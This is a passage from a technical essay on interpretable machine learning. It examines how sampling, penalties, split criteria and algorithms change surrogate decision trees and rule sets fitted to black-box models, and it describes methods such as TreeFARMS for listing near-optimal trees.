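For a gap of 0.001 and $\sigma = 0.2$, this is $2 \times 0.04 \times 1.28^2 / 0.001^2$, or about 131,000 inputs for a single split. TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 is less than a hundredth of that. The loan network gives yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, which raises $\sigma$ to about 0.46, so choosing between income and savings would take about 700,000 inputs. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement. If two splits tie exactly, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do at the root when the teacher is $x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are interchangeable, no amount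 of data is enough.

Nobody knows $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ in advance, so the procedure enlarges the sample in stages. It draws a first batch of $n$ inputs and calculates the p-value $p_n$, the predicted probability that a fresh batch would reverse the order. If $p_n$ is above $\alpha$, the next sample size is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_{p_n}}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the first batch has 10,000 inputs and shows a gap of exactly 0.001, with $\sigma = 0.2$. Then $z_{p_n}$ is 0.35 and the formula gives a required sample size of about 131,000 inputs. The first batch will rarely estimate the gap this accurately, because the standard error is 0.002, twice the gap, so the procedure usually needs several rounds.

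A real node has many candidate splits, so Zhou and colleagues compare the current best with each rival and add up the p-values, which gives an upper bound on the chance that any rival would win next time. This is a version of the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. If 20 rivals are equally close, each comparison is allowed only 0.005 of the total 0.1, so $z$ rises from 1.28 to 2.58 and the required sample roughly quadruples. To limit the number of rivals, the procedure considers only cut-offs halfway between neighbouring values in the original training data and discards candidates that are clearly worse. It also caps the pseudo-data at each node, and if it reaches the cap, it takes whichever split is ahead.

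The pseudo-inputs are real training examples with a little random noise added, and the procedure occasionally moves a categorical value to a neighbouring category. Starting from whole examples preserves more of the relationships between variables than drawing each variable separately, as TREPAN does.

### How often the same tree comes back

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with five inputs and an almost tree-shaped relationship between inputs and labels. They trained one random forest on 1,000 examples, then fitted 100 trees to imitate that same forest at each of three caps, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pseudo-inputs per node. Each tree had five layers, including the root. All 100 trees had the same structure only at the highest cap.

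The trees agreed with the forest's labels about 95% of the time on average, and raising the cap did not noticeably improve this. An analyst who looked only at fidelity would therefore not have known that the trees built with the lower caps varied from run to run.

In a medical example, the forest predicted severe depression from an 88-question screening survey of 836 patients. The goal was a short questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. With a cap of 500,000 pseudo-inputs per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It asks each patient at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time.

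Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven more data sets and compared their method with one that builds the whole tree from a single pseudo-sample nine times the size of the training set. Each cell in the table summarizes 100 surrogate trees fitted to one fixed forest.

| Data set | Distinct trees, single sample | Distinct trees, adaptive sampling | Runs giving the commonest tree, adaptive sampling |
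|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depression screen | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With the single sample, nearly every run gave a different tree on seven of the eight data sets. Adaptive sampling made the trees more stable on every data set, but on the car and red wine data the most common tree still appeared in fewer than one run in five. Adaptive sampling also used far more data, with up to 500,000 inputs for each node, while the single samples contained roughly 3,000 to 28,000 for a whole tree. Zhou and colleagues expect the single-sample method to be about as stable if it starts with an enormous sample, so most of the benefit probably comes from the number of queries.

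Whole trees are harder to reproduce than single splits. A full binary tree of depth five has 31 splits. If each split recurred in 95% of runs, independently of the others, the whole tree would recur in about 20%. For the whole tree to recur in 86% of runs, each split would have to recur in about 99.5%, well above the test's 90% target. Summing the p-values makes the test conservative, which probably explains part of the difference.

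An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016), shows that agreement between runs falls with depth. Zhou and Hooker imitated a forest for the same depression survey with a cap of 1,000,000. The trees were identical through four layers of questions in 92 of 100 runs. At the fifth layer, they had ten different structures, and the most common appeared in 68 runs. This is lower than the later 86, which is odd given the higher cap. The two studies may have imitated different forests, since the later benchmark trained its forest on 500 of the 836 patients.

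### Neural networks as teachers

The teachers in these experiments were all random forests. The test for a split needs only the teacher's outputs, so the sample-size formula also applies to neural networks. But the experiments do not show how small the gaps between competing splits typically are when the teacher is a network, and the required sample size depends on the square of that gap.

Lu and Lee's distillation decision tree extends the idea to regression and several splitting criteria. They prove that if a node has a unique best split, the fitted split converges to it as the pseudo-data grow. If several splits tie for best, the fitted split "oscillates" among them however large the sample becomes. An analyst can detect this by refitting the node many times and recording how often each variable is chosen and how its cut-offs are distributed when it is.

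Their algorithm builds this check into the tree. At each node it typically draws 100 batches of pseudo-data, finds the best split in each, and adopts the most common result. On a simulated function of two variables, with a random forest as teacher, eight of the nine splits used the same variable in every repetition, and the ninth used the same variable in 97% of them. Voting helps less when the candidate splits are almost equally good. With batches of 1,000 inputs from the loan network, income beats savings in about 53% of batches, so it would win a majority of 100 batches only about two times in three.

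Lu and Lee also give an approximate 95% confidence interval for a cut-off, which extends $3(b-a)/(2n)$ on either side of the fitted value for a variable that runs from $a$ to $b$ and a sample of $n$ inputs. They checked it on a teacher whose output jumps at a single point, the favourable case. The interval is much too narrow for a teacher whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1, as a network's might. With 10,000 inputs its half-width is 0.00015, but by a standard calculation the fitted cut-off has a standard error of about 0.003.

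They demonstrate the method on random forests, a support vector machine, a weighted combination of eight models and a forest for survival times, but not on a neural network by itself. The closest evidence comes from *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), which describes training networks so that small decision trees can imitate them. This training repeatedly fits a tree to the network and penalises the network if the tree needs long paths. Separate fits gave trees of different sizes, which made the penalty unreliable. The paper recommends pruning the trees and removing randomness from the fitting algorithm. These changes make training steadier, but a deterministic algorithm still settles near-ties arbitrarily, even though it settles them the same way each time it runs on the same data.

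### Rules that recur across many trees

A rule such as "if income is high and job is steady, approve" is one path through a tree, so lists of rules extracted from trees inherit the trees' instability. Bénard and colleagues report that two popular methods, RuleFit and Node harvest, produce quite different lists when run repeatedly on the same data, because both begin by growing random trees.

Their alternative, SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set), keeps the rules that recur across a large forest:

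1. Restrict each variable's cut-offs to a few fixed points, typically those that divide the data into ten equal parts.
2. Grow a forest in which every tree sees a random sample of the data and every split considers a random selection of variables. SIRUS typically uses about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest.
3. Count the share of trees that contain each rule, and keep the rules whose share exceeds a threshold $p_0$.
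4. Remove rules that merely combine more frequent ones, and average the outputs of the rest.

To measure stability, they run the procedure on two independent samples and compare the resulting sets of rules, $P$ and $P'$, with the Dice-Sorensen index:

$$S = \frac{2\,|P \cap P'|}{|P| + |P'|}.$$

From the records of 887 *Titanic* passengers, SIRUS produced seven rules, mostly about sex, class and fare. When Bénard and colleagues varied the training data by cross-validation, two runs shared five to six rules on average, an overlap index of about 0.7 to 0.86.

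They also prove that the index approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that no rule's long-run share exactly equals $p_0$. In a finite sample, a rule whose share is close to the threshold will still appear in some lists and not in others. Restricting the cut-offs matters partly because the index counts only exact matches. With continuous variables and unrestricted cut-offs, two trees from independent samples will practically never use exactly the same number, so the index is zero even if every cut-off agrees to three decimal places. But SIRUS was still more stable when Bénard and colleagues gave the competing methods the same fixed cut-offs. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to numerical outputs and reports shorter, more stable lists than competing rule algorithms at comparable accuracy.

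For the loan network, such a forest would contain many trees that start with income and many that start with savings. The rule about income and job and the rule about savings and guarantor would have nearly equal shares, so with a suitable threshold the list could include both. A single shallow tree has room for only one. Including both rules is an advantage over making one tree reproducible, although the reader then has to interpret an average of several overlapping rules.

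SIRUS was designed for real labels, but it also works on a teacher's outputs. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of explaining a random forest on 11 simulations and 67 real or benchmark data sets in *Interpreting Random Forests*. For numerical outputs, SIRUS was among the methods that most closely reproduced the forest's use of variables. They caution that because SIRUS favors recurring rules, it may leave out rarer structures that contribute to the forest's predictions.

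### Local linear surrogates

LIME fits its linear model to the teacher's outputs on random variations of the input. A new set of variations gives new weights, and sometimes a different list of important variables. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) applies the same remedy as for trees. It uses a test based on the central limit theorem to determine how many variations a stable explanation needs.

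The number may be large. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's weights come within $\epsilon$ of their limiting values with high probability if the number of samples is of the order of

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta),$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the explanation, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood around the input. The factor $2^{4d}$ means that each additional feature multiplies the bound by at least 16. This many samples is enough, but the result does not show that LIME needs so many, and in practice the weights may settle much sooner.

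LIME appears stable in some measurements. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares explanations from repeated runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. Most scores exceed 0.95, both for LIME's linear version and for two tree-based versions. But changes among the less important variables barely affect cosine similarity. If one run assigns weights of 1, 0.1 and 0 to three variables and the next assigns 1, 0 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.99, even though the second most important variable has changed. The paper also notes that near-perfect stability often results from an inflexible surrogate. A surrogate that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable but useless for explaining individual predictions.

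### What a reproducible tree leaves open

With a million pseudo-inputs per node, the loan analyst would nearly always get the tree about income and a steady job. The extra data would not widen the gap in faithfulness, though. The tree about savings and a guarantor would still be only 0.2 percentage points less faithful, and the network would still use all four properties. Stabilising the tree can even hide the problem, since an analyst who gets the same tree 100 times has no reason to suspect that another is almost as faithful.

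Zhou and colleagues distinguish trees that replace the original model from trees that explain it. The structure of a replacement tree, as in the depression questionnaire, is the reason for each decision, even if chance helped to determine that structure. If the tree is meant to explain the original model, they require the explanation to be reproducible. That requirement is reasonable, but the loan example shows that it is not sufficient. The approximation-tree procedure produces better evidence as a by-product, because a node that needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, or reaches the cap, probably has a close competing split. An analyst could report that split alongside the winning one.

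Repeating the fit also does not test the effect of retraining the teacher. In Zhou and colleagues' approximation-tree study, the 100 trees in each experiment imitated one fixed forest, so the study leaves open whether a forest trained on a different sample would lead to a different tree. Lu and Lee's example on Boston house prices shows that changing the teacher can change which features the tree ranks highest. The tree that imitated a random forest gave most importance to residents' social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. The tree that imitated a support vector machine trained on the same data had the crime rate among its top three features, but not pollution.

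Some evidence on retraining neural networks comes from a method that selects important input features instead of fitting a tree. *GRAFT* (2026) applies such a method to graph neural networks, which process items together with the links between them, and compares the features selected in training runs with different random seeds. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either. The index ranged from 0.11 to 1.00 depending on the data set and the type of network.

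## How the fitting algorithm and its settings choose the explanation

Refitting a surrogate on fresh data shows how much of the explanation depends on chance, but not how much depends on the fitting procedure, which stays the same in every run. With a fixed penalty or size limit, the procedure can return the same surrogate every time from a set of equally faithful ones, so the explanation looks stable even though another reasonable setting would have produced a different one.

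Analysts often make these choices without noticing. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier*, a widely used Python tool for fitting trees, lists default values for all 12 settings. An analyst can therefore fit a surrogate in one line of code without deciding how to score splits, when to stop splitting or how to break ties.

### Penalties and size limits

Take the teacher $f = x_1 + x_2$ again, with a correlation of 0.99 between the inputs. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights. With a penalty of 0.1, it minimises

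$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - ax_1 - bx_2)^2\big] + 0.1\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

The surrogate $x_1 + x_2$ has no error and a penalty of 0.2, while $2x_1$ has an error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.4. Squaring penalizes one large weight more than two smaller ones with the same sum, so the minimum has equal weights, $a = b = 1.99/2.09 \approx 0.95$. The surrogate with these weights has an $R^2$ of 0.998.

If the analyst allows only one variable, the two inputs tie exactly, as before, and the fit keeps whichever varied more in the sample. A new sample reverses the choice half the time, no matter how large the samples are. So one analyst reports that the network relies equally on both inputs, and another reports that it relies on $x_1$ alone. The fidelities of their surrogates differ by 0.003.

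An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, does not break this tie, despite its reputation for removing variables. If neither weight is negative, $|a| + |b|$ depends only on their sum, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ have the same penalty. The algorithm then chooses equal weights because they give a lower error.

Ridge regression nearly recovers this teacher's weights, but only because they are equal. The table gives the weights $(a, b)$ that each rule returns in the population for three teachers, with the same correlation of 0.99.

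| Fitting rule | Teacher $x_1 + x_2$ | Teacher $2x_1$ | Teacher $3x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Ridge penalty of 0.1 | (0.95, 0.95) | (1.04, 0.86) | (1.13, 0.77) |
| L1 penalty of 0.1 | (0.97, 0.97) | (1.95, 0) | (1.96, 0) |
| One variable only | (1.99, 0) or (0, 1.99) | (2, 0) | (2.01, 0) |

Every surrogate in the table has an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Yet ridge regression gives roughly the same explanation of all three teachers, including one that ignores $x_2$ and one whose output falls as $x_2$ rises. The L1 penalty does well on the first two but misses the negative weight in the third. The unpenalised fit is exact each time, but only because these teachers are linear. For a neural network, which is seldom linear, it returns the best linear approximation on the inputs used.

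Size limits matter more when there are many inputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required each leaf of a surrogate tree to contain at least a tenth of the training data, which allows at most ten leaves and nine splits. In one of their simulations, 50 yes-or-no inputs had equal effects on the outcome. A tree under that limit can split on at most nine of them, so it leaves out at least 41 inputs that are just as important.

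### Which inputs the surrogate is fitted on

Sampling can change an explanation as much as a penalty can. If the analyst keeps the ridge penalty at 0.1 but draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, as TREPAN does with its pseudo-data, the weights for the teacher $3x_1 - x_2$ change from (1.13, 0.77) to (2.73, −0.91). The weight on $x_2$ changes sign and becomes nearly correct. Independent sampling also makes it clear that the one-variable surrogate of $x_1 + x_2$ leaves out a variable that matters, because its $R^2$ falls from 0.995 to 0.5. But a real network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones.

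For local surrogates such as LIME, the analyst also has to decide how far the neighbourhood extends. Herbinger and colleagues note that different definitions of the neighbourhood can lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose a network has learned $y = x \sin x$ and we want to explain its output at $x = 2$. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the best straight line has a slope of about +0.08. If we sample evenly between 0 and 4, the slope is −0.49. Each line is the best fit for a different neighbourhood, so they don't belong to the same Rashomon set. A reader who sees only "the output falls as $x$ rises" can't tell which neighbourhood the analyst used.

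### Split criteria, stopping rules and seeds

A tree-fitting algorithm usually chooses each split by a measure of purity rather than by fidelity. scikit-learn's user guide *Decision Trees* gives formulas for two such measures, Gini impurity and entropy. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ for a group in which a share $p_k$ of the labels belongs to class $k$. Both measures are zero when all the labels in a group are the same, but they can rank splits differently.

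Suppose a network approves 400 of 800 applicants, and an analyst compares two questions for the root of a tree:

- Income: the network approves 320 of the 400 applicants with high incomes and 80 of the 400 with low incomes. The average Gini impurity is 0.320 and the average entropy is 0.722.
- Savings: the network approves all 200 applicants with large savings and 200 of the other 600. The average Gini impurity is 0.333 and the average entropy is 0.689.

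The tree splits first on income under Gini impurity, but on savings under entropy, which gives more weight to the completely pure group. A tree with only one split is more faithful if it uses income (80% against 75%), but neither criterion measures faithfulness directly, and further splits could reverse the order.

The stopping rule determines how much of the network's behaviour the tree leaves out. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until the leaves are pure, which can produce a tree too large to read. One remedy is to prune the tree by minimising

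$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\widetilde{T}|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the average impurity of the leaves, $|\widetilde{T}|$ is the number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the price of each leaf. Consider the teacher that takes the majority vote of three independent yes-or-no inputs. A tree with one question has two leaves and an average Gini impurity of 0.375, and an exact tree has six leaves and an impurity of zero. The four extra leaves are worth their price if $\alpha$ is below $0.375/4$, or about 0.094. With $\alpha = 0.10$ the analyst gets a tree in which one input decides everything, and with $\alpha = 0.09$ a tree that shows the majority vote.

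At $\alpha = 0.10$, the random seed may determine which input that is. According to scikit-learn, the program chooses at random among splits that improve the criterion equally. If each of the eight possible combinations of votes appears equally often in the data, the three inputs tie exactly, so the same data and settings can produce a tree based on any one of them.

### Four algorithms, the same teachers

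Herbinger and colleagues compared four algorithms for fitting trees with a linear model in each leaf. SLIM tries every cut-off of every variable, fits a linear model on each side and keeps the split with the lowest squared error. The other three first choose a variable with a statistical test, then look for a cut-off. GUIDE tests whether a variable predicts where the current linear model's output is too high or too low. MOB tests whether the linear model's weights shift as the variable changes. CTree uses a related test that detects gradual changes better than MOB's but abrupt ones less well.

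They ran each algorithm 100 times on three simulated problems, with 1,000 training examples per run. In the "smooth" problem, the effect of one numerical input changes gradually with another. In the "subgroup" problem, the effect of an input changes abruptly between groups, and the "mixed" problem combines the two. The table shows averages for surrogates of an XGBoost model, using the settings that gave the four algorithms the most similar tree sizes on the smooth and mixed problems. Fidelity is $R^2$ on test data.

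| Algorithm | Smooth: leaves | Smooth: fidelity | Subgroup: leaves | Subgroup: fidelity | Subgroup: splits on $x_2$ | Mixed: fidelity | Mixed: splits on yes-or-no inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 0% | 0.976 | 9% |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 0% | 0.976 | 13% |
| MOB | 12.9 | 0.991 | 14.6 | 0.977 | 86% | 0.975 | 3% |
| CTree | 14.1 | 0.990 | 13.5 | 0.956 | 98% | 0.974 | 0.5% |

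On the smooth problem, the algorithms were almost equally faithful, but some algorithms' trees varied more than others'. SLIM and GUIDE trees had between 8 and 17 leaves, and MOB trees had between 11 and 15. Among the smaller trees, those from MOB and CTree also divided the inputs more consistently from run to run, as measured by the Rand index.

The stopping threshold mattered more for some algorithms than for others. Lowering the improvement that SLIM requires for another split (from 0.15 to 0.05) increased its average tree from 2.3 leaves to 14.3, while fidelity rose only from 0.963 to 0.991. MOB stops splitting when its test is no longer significant. Relaxing the significance level from 0.001 to 0.05 increased its average tree only from 10.9 leaves to 12.9, and had no effect when the teacher was a linear model with the correct interaction term. That teacher's outputs contain no noise,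 so even a small misfit is statistically significant. The trees probably stopped at around 16 leaves because each leaf needed at least 50 examples, and halving 1,000 examples five times would leave about 31 per leaf.

The algorithms produced different splits on the subgroup problem. The slope of the output with respect to $x_2$ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on whether $x_3$ is 0 or 1 and whether $x_1$ is above its average. SLIM and GUIDE split on $x_3$ and $x_1$ and found these four groups. MOB and CTree mostly cut $x_2$ into bands. This can work fairly well because the effect of $x_3$ is nearly constant within a narrow band, so a linear model can represent it. However, the bands require many more leaves.

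This example does not show equally faithful surrogates disagreeing, because CTree's fidelity was 0.031 lower than SLIM's, and MOB's was 0.010 lower with more than three times as many leaves. Anyone who compared the algorithms would have chosen SLIM or GUIDE. An analyst who had only CTree would have seen a fidelity of 0.956 and had no particular reason to try another algorithm.

The four algorithms performed much more similarly on the mixed problem, averaging between 14 and 15.1 leaves, with average fidelities within about 0.002 of one another. A typical GUIDE tree split on a yes-or-no input once or twice, while CTree made fewer than one such split per ten trees. MOB and CTree also gave more consistent partitions on this problem, so an analyst who chose the most stable algorithm would have got trees that rarely split on the yes-or-no inputs.

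The kind of model in the leaves also affects the splits. In another experiment, Herbinger and colleagues fitted SLIM trees to a teacher with several curved effects. With straight-line models in the leaves, the trees averaged about 20 leaves, and 61% of the splits used a variable that did not interact with any other. These splits served only to approximate curves with straight segments. With flexible curves in the leaves, the trees averaged about two leaves and had no such splits. A reader who takes splits as evidence of distinct groups would therefore be misled by the trees with straight-line models, even though the algorithm and the teacher were the same.

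### Variables with many possible cut-offs

CART, the standard tree-fitting algorithm, compares every possible split, so it favors variables that can be split in many ways. *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects* (2014) gives the number of possible splits as $k-1$ for an ordered variable with $k$ distinct values and $2^{k-1}-1$ for an unordered one. With ten values, that is 9 or 511 splits, compared with one for a yes-or-no variable.

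A useless variable with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck. If one split has a 5% chance of reaching a given score, the best of 20 independent splits has a 64% chance. Neighbouring cut-offs produce similar groups, so a variable with 20 cut-offs has a smaller advantage than this. The bias also affects the importance scores that analysts read off a finished tree. According to the scikit-learn documentation, impurity-based scores can be misleading for variables with many distinct values.

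Algorithms such as GUIDE, MOB and CTree address the problem by testing variables before looking for cut-offs. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (2019) finds that they differ in their ability to detect real effects, largely depending on how the test measures the current model's misfit. Tests that keep the size of each error did much better in many scenarios than tests that keep only its sign, as GUIDE's does. Corrections can also go too far, and the 2014 paper on treatment effects cites CHAID, an older algorithm whose adjustment for multiple splits favours variables with few possible splits.

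In this literature, "unbiased" means that every variable is equally likely to be chosen when none has an effect. But a network that someone wants to explain presumably does depend on its inputs. *Enhanced Survival Trees* (2025) cautions that methods designed for the no-effect case may introduce biases when effects exist. It proposes finding the best split for each variable on one part of the data and comparing those splits on another. This should suit surrogates well, because the analyst can query the network for a fresh comparison sample.

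It is unclear how serious the bias is for surrogates. In one of Herbinger and colleagues' simulations, which included several irrelevant inputs, no algorithm split on an irrelevant input when imitating a noise-free linear model. On the original noisy data, 7% of SLIM's trees and 10% of GUIDE's used at least one irrelevant input, even though GUIDE is meant to be unbiased. Imitating a noise-free model thus seems to offer some protection against useless variables. I still expect the bias to matter when a yes-or-no variable and one with many possible values carry nearly the same information, because a small advantage is then enough to decide which one appears in the tree.

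### Close in predictions, different in variables

Mairhöfer and colleagues tested more directly whether the surrogates that best match a model's outputs also best match the variables it uses. They compared surrogates with a random forest, because the variables it splits on can be listed. They scored each method separately on how well its predictions and its choice of variables matched the forest's.

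The rankings for predictions and variables often differed. On 28 real or benchmark data sets with numerical outcomes, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions 23 times. MRT, which picks out the forest's most typical tree, usually matched the forest's variables best, but its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. On 39 classification data sets, the rule-extraction method inTrees had the best average rank for predictions, and MRT again had the best for variables.

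MRT succeeds partly because it chooses a tree by comparing which variables the forest's trees split on and where, which is close to what the structural score measures. Its trees can also be huge, so they have room for nearly every variable. In one simulation they had as many as 671 splits, and MRT used all 92 irrelevant inputs. Such a tree may well be an accurate description of a forest that splits on noise, but it is not a readable explanation.

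The comparisons without MRT are therefore more informative. In the simulations with linear effects, a linear surrogate was among the closest to the forest's predictions but matched its variables poorly. In a simulation where the label depended on an exclusive-or of two inputs, RuleFit predicted the forest's labels best but also matched its variables poorly. Node harvest did well on both measures in the simulations with numerical outcomes, so the two goals do not always conflict, but it failed on more than half of the real data sets. The study did not tune any method to individual data sets, so the rankings could change with other settings.

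*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from comparing several surrogates of a simulator using SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Pairs of surrogates with more similar predictions also had more similar explanations, and the correlation was highly significant. The paper argues that if several different surrogates agree in both their predictions and their explanations, the agreement is very unlikely to be an artefact of the algorithms.

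The correlation is evidence that poor fidelity causes some disagreement between explanations. It is weaker evidence about surrogates that all have high fidelity, because the best surrogates can still differ greatly even when the correlation across good and bad ones is strong. Agreement between different methods can also be misleading. For the teacher $3x_1 - x_2$, the ridge penalty, the L1 penalty and the one-variable limit all give $x_1$ a positive weight, and none gives $x_2$ a negative weight. They agree because each penalizes or rules out large weights of opposite sign.

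The freedom to choose among surrogates is a greater concern when the person choosing has an interest in the result. Aïvodji and colleagues show that a highly faithful surrogate can make a network look much fairer than it is.

### What simplicity can justify

When several surrogates are of similar quality, Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the simplest stable one whose performance is not meaningfully worse. This is sensible advice for someone who needs a readable summary, but it is a much weaker guide to what the teacher relies on.

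Simplicity has several meanings, which can lead to opposite choices of surrogate. For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$, minimizing the squared weights gives a surrogate that uses both inputs equally, while minimizing the number of variables gives one that ignores an input. A tree's simplicity also depends on what is counted. SLIM's trees look compact partly because counting only splits leaves out the weights of the linear model in each leaf.

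A surrogate can also be simple because it leaves things out. In a simulation with seven relevant inputs, the method that usually produced the smallest trees found four of the inputs, while node harvest found six with a much larger set of rules. Choosing the simplest surrogate is a good way to learn about the teacher only if there is an independent reason to think the teacher is simple, and ordinary training doesn't provide one.

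Tree regularization tries to supply one by changing the network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* trains a network with weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}(y_n, \hat y_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where the first term is the usual prediction error, and $\Omega(\theta)$ is the average number of questions that an input passes through in a tree fitted to the network. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the network to behave like a small tree. Tree-fitting has no usable gradient, so a second, small network learns to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and training uses that estimate.

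On a simulated task with a strong penalty, seven of ten networks trained from different random starting weights led to exactly the same tree structure. The other three trees had the same splits plus some extra branches. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. This test is more demanding than refitting trees to one fixed model, because each tree came from a new network. But the task was a favourable one, because a short rule had generated the labels and the networks could be both simple and accurate.

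When no small tree suits the whole problem, the paper suggests a separate tree for each of several groups chosen by experts, such as patients with different degrees of organ failure. The penalty then applies to the groups that need the most complicated trees, so oversimplifying a group that is already simple does not reduce it.

On 12 prediction tasks, mostly medical, the trees fitted to networks trained in this way agreed with them on 81% to 93% of test cases, so even these networks are not trees. The penalty also depends only on the length of the paths. If two inputs are nearly identical, a tree that splits on one incurs the same penalty as a tree that splits on the other, and a network that both trees imitate well can have a low penalty. Tree regularization can make it much more plausible that a short explanation is close to the truth, but it does not guarantee that only one short explanation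 fits.

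## Listing every near-optimal tree or rule set

Trying several algorithms and settings finds some of the surrogates that fit a network about equally well, but it doesn't show how many others exist. For small trees and rule sets, an algorithm can list every member of the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) did this for Monk2, a small benchmark with 17 yes-or-no features, and listed about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method for sampling trees found 488 distinct trees, and methods that refit trees to many subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods fell outside the Rashomon set.

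### How TreeFARMS builds the list

The algorithm, TreeFARMS, takes a table of yes-or-no features with a label for each row. It scores a tree $t$ by

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \text{error}(t) + \lambda \times \text{leaves}(t),$$

where the error is the share of rows that the tree labels wrongly and $\lambda$ is a charge for each leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the rows. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best score.

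Xin and colleagues designed TreeFARMS for real labels, but the calculation does not depend on where the labels come from. If the labels are a network's outputs, the error is one minus the fidelity, and the algorithm lists surrogates of the network. No published study appears to use TreeFARMS or its successors this way.

Suppose the analyst is explaining the earlier loan network, which approves applicants with either a high income and a steady job or large savings and a guarantor. The sample has exactly the proportions given before, and the analyst allows two questions per path, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

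1. TreeFARMS finds the best tree with an existing algorithm, GOSDT. This tree approves people with a high income and a steady job. It disagrees with the network about 13.4% of applicants and has three leaves, so its score is 0.164 and the threshold for the set is 0.167.
2. It grows trees from the root, treating some leaves as final and others as open to further splits. Each partial tree has a lower bound, which is the error in its final leaves plus the charge for all its leaves so far. Splitting an open leaf cannot undo errors elsewhere, so no completed version can score below the bound. For example, take a tree that splits on income and refuses everyone with a high income. That leaf alone gets 20% of all applicants wrong, and with two leaves the bound is 0.22. TreeFARMS discards the tree without trying any of the ways to divide the low-income applicants.
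3. It tightens the bound where it can. If some rows have identical features but different labels, every tree must get the minority wrong, so those errors count even in open leaves. Any further split also adds at least one leaf, so the algorithm stops extending a tree whose bound plus $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold.
4. For each group of rows that remains, it collects all the acceptable subtrees, then joins left and right subtrees whose combined score is within the threshold.

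The resulting list has four trees, two that use income and job, in either order, and two that use savings and guarantor, in either order. Merging each predictively equivalent pair leaves the analyst with both competing explanations, whereas an ordinary fit would have returned one.

Lists from real data are much longer. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a tolerance of 15% admit about $10^{12}$ trees. The error can take only about as many values as there are rows, so very many subtrees have the same score. TreeFARMS can represent such large sets because it groups subtrees that handle the same rows with the same score, and stores links between groups instead of whole trees. If 1,000 interchangeable subtrees can go on the left of a split and 1,000 on the right, one link represents a million trees. When the complete list would not fit in memory, an analyst can draw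 trees uniformly at random from this structure.

### Faster ways to get the list

TreeFARMS requires an analyst to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing whether it will admit ten trees or a trillion, and a search that runs out of time may have missed the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves this by producing the trees in order, starting with the best. The algorithm keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next must replace either the left subtree, for a score of 0.50, or the right one, for 0.42. The algorithm returns the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. It computes more subtrees only as needed, and the analyst can stop after 100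 trees or a million.

SORTeD also saves time at the bottom of the tree by counting how often each pair of features occurs together among the positive and negative rows. From these counts it can score every tree of depth two without dividing the data again. In tests on 30 data sets, with Rashomon sets of ten to a million trees, it was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. It can also list regression trees ranked by squared error, which would suit a teacher whose outputs are numbers.

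Both algorithms are exact, but in the worst case their running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of features and the depth. PRAXIS, described by Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, is faster but does not guarantee a complete list. For each possible split, it quickly builds one good subtree on each side. If their scores add up to more than the threshold, it drops the split. Otherwise it searches the left side for subtrees that score no more than the threshold minus the score of the quick right-hand subtree, and then searches the right side in the same way. If it finds a better subtree on one side, it raises the limit for the other side and searches that side again.

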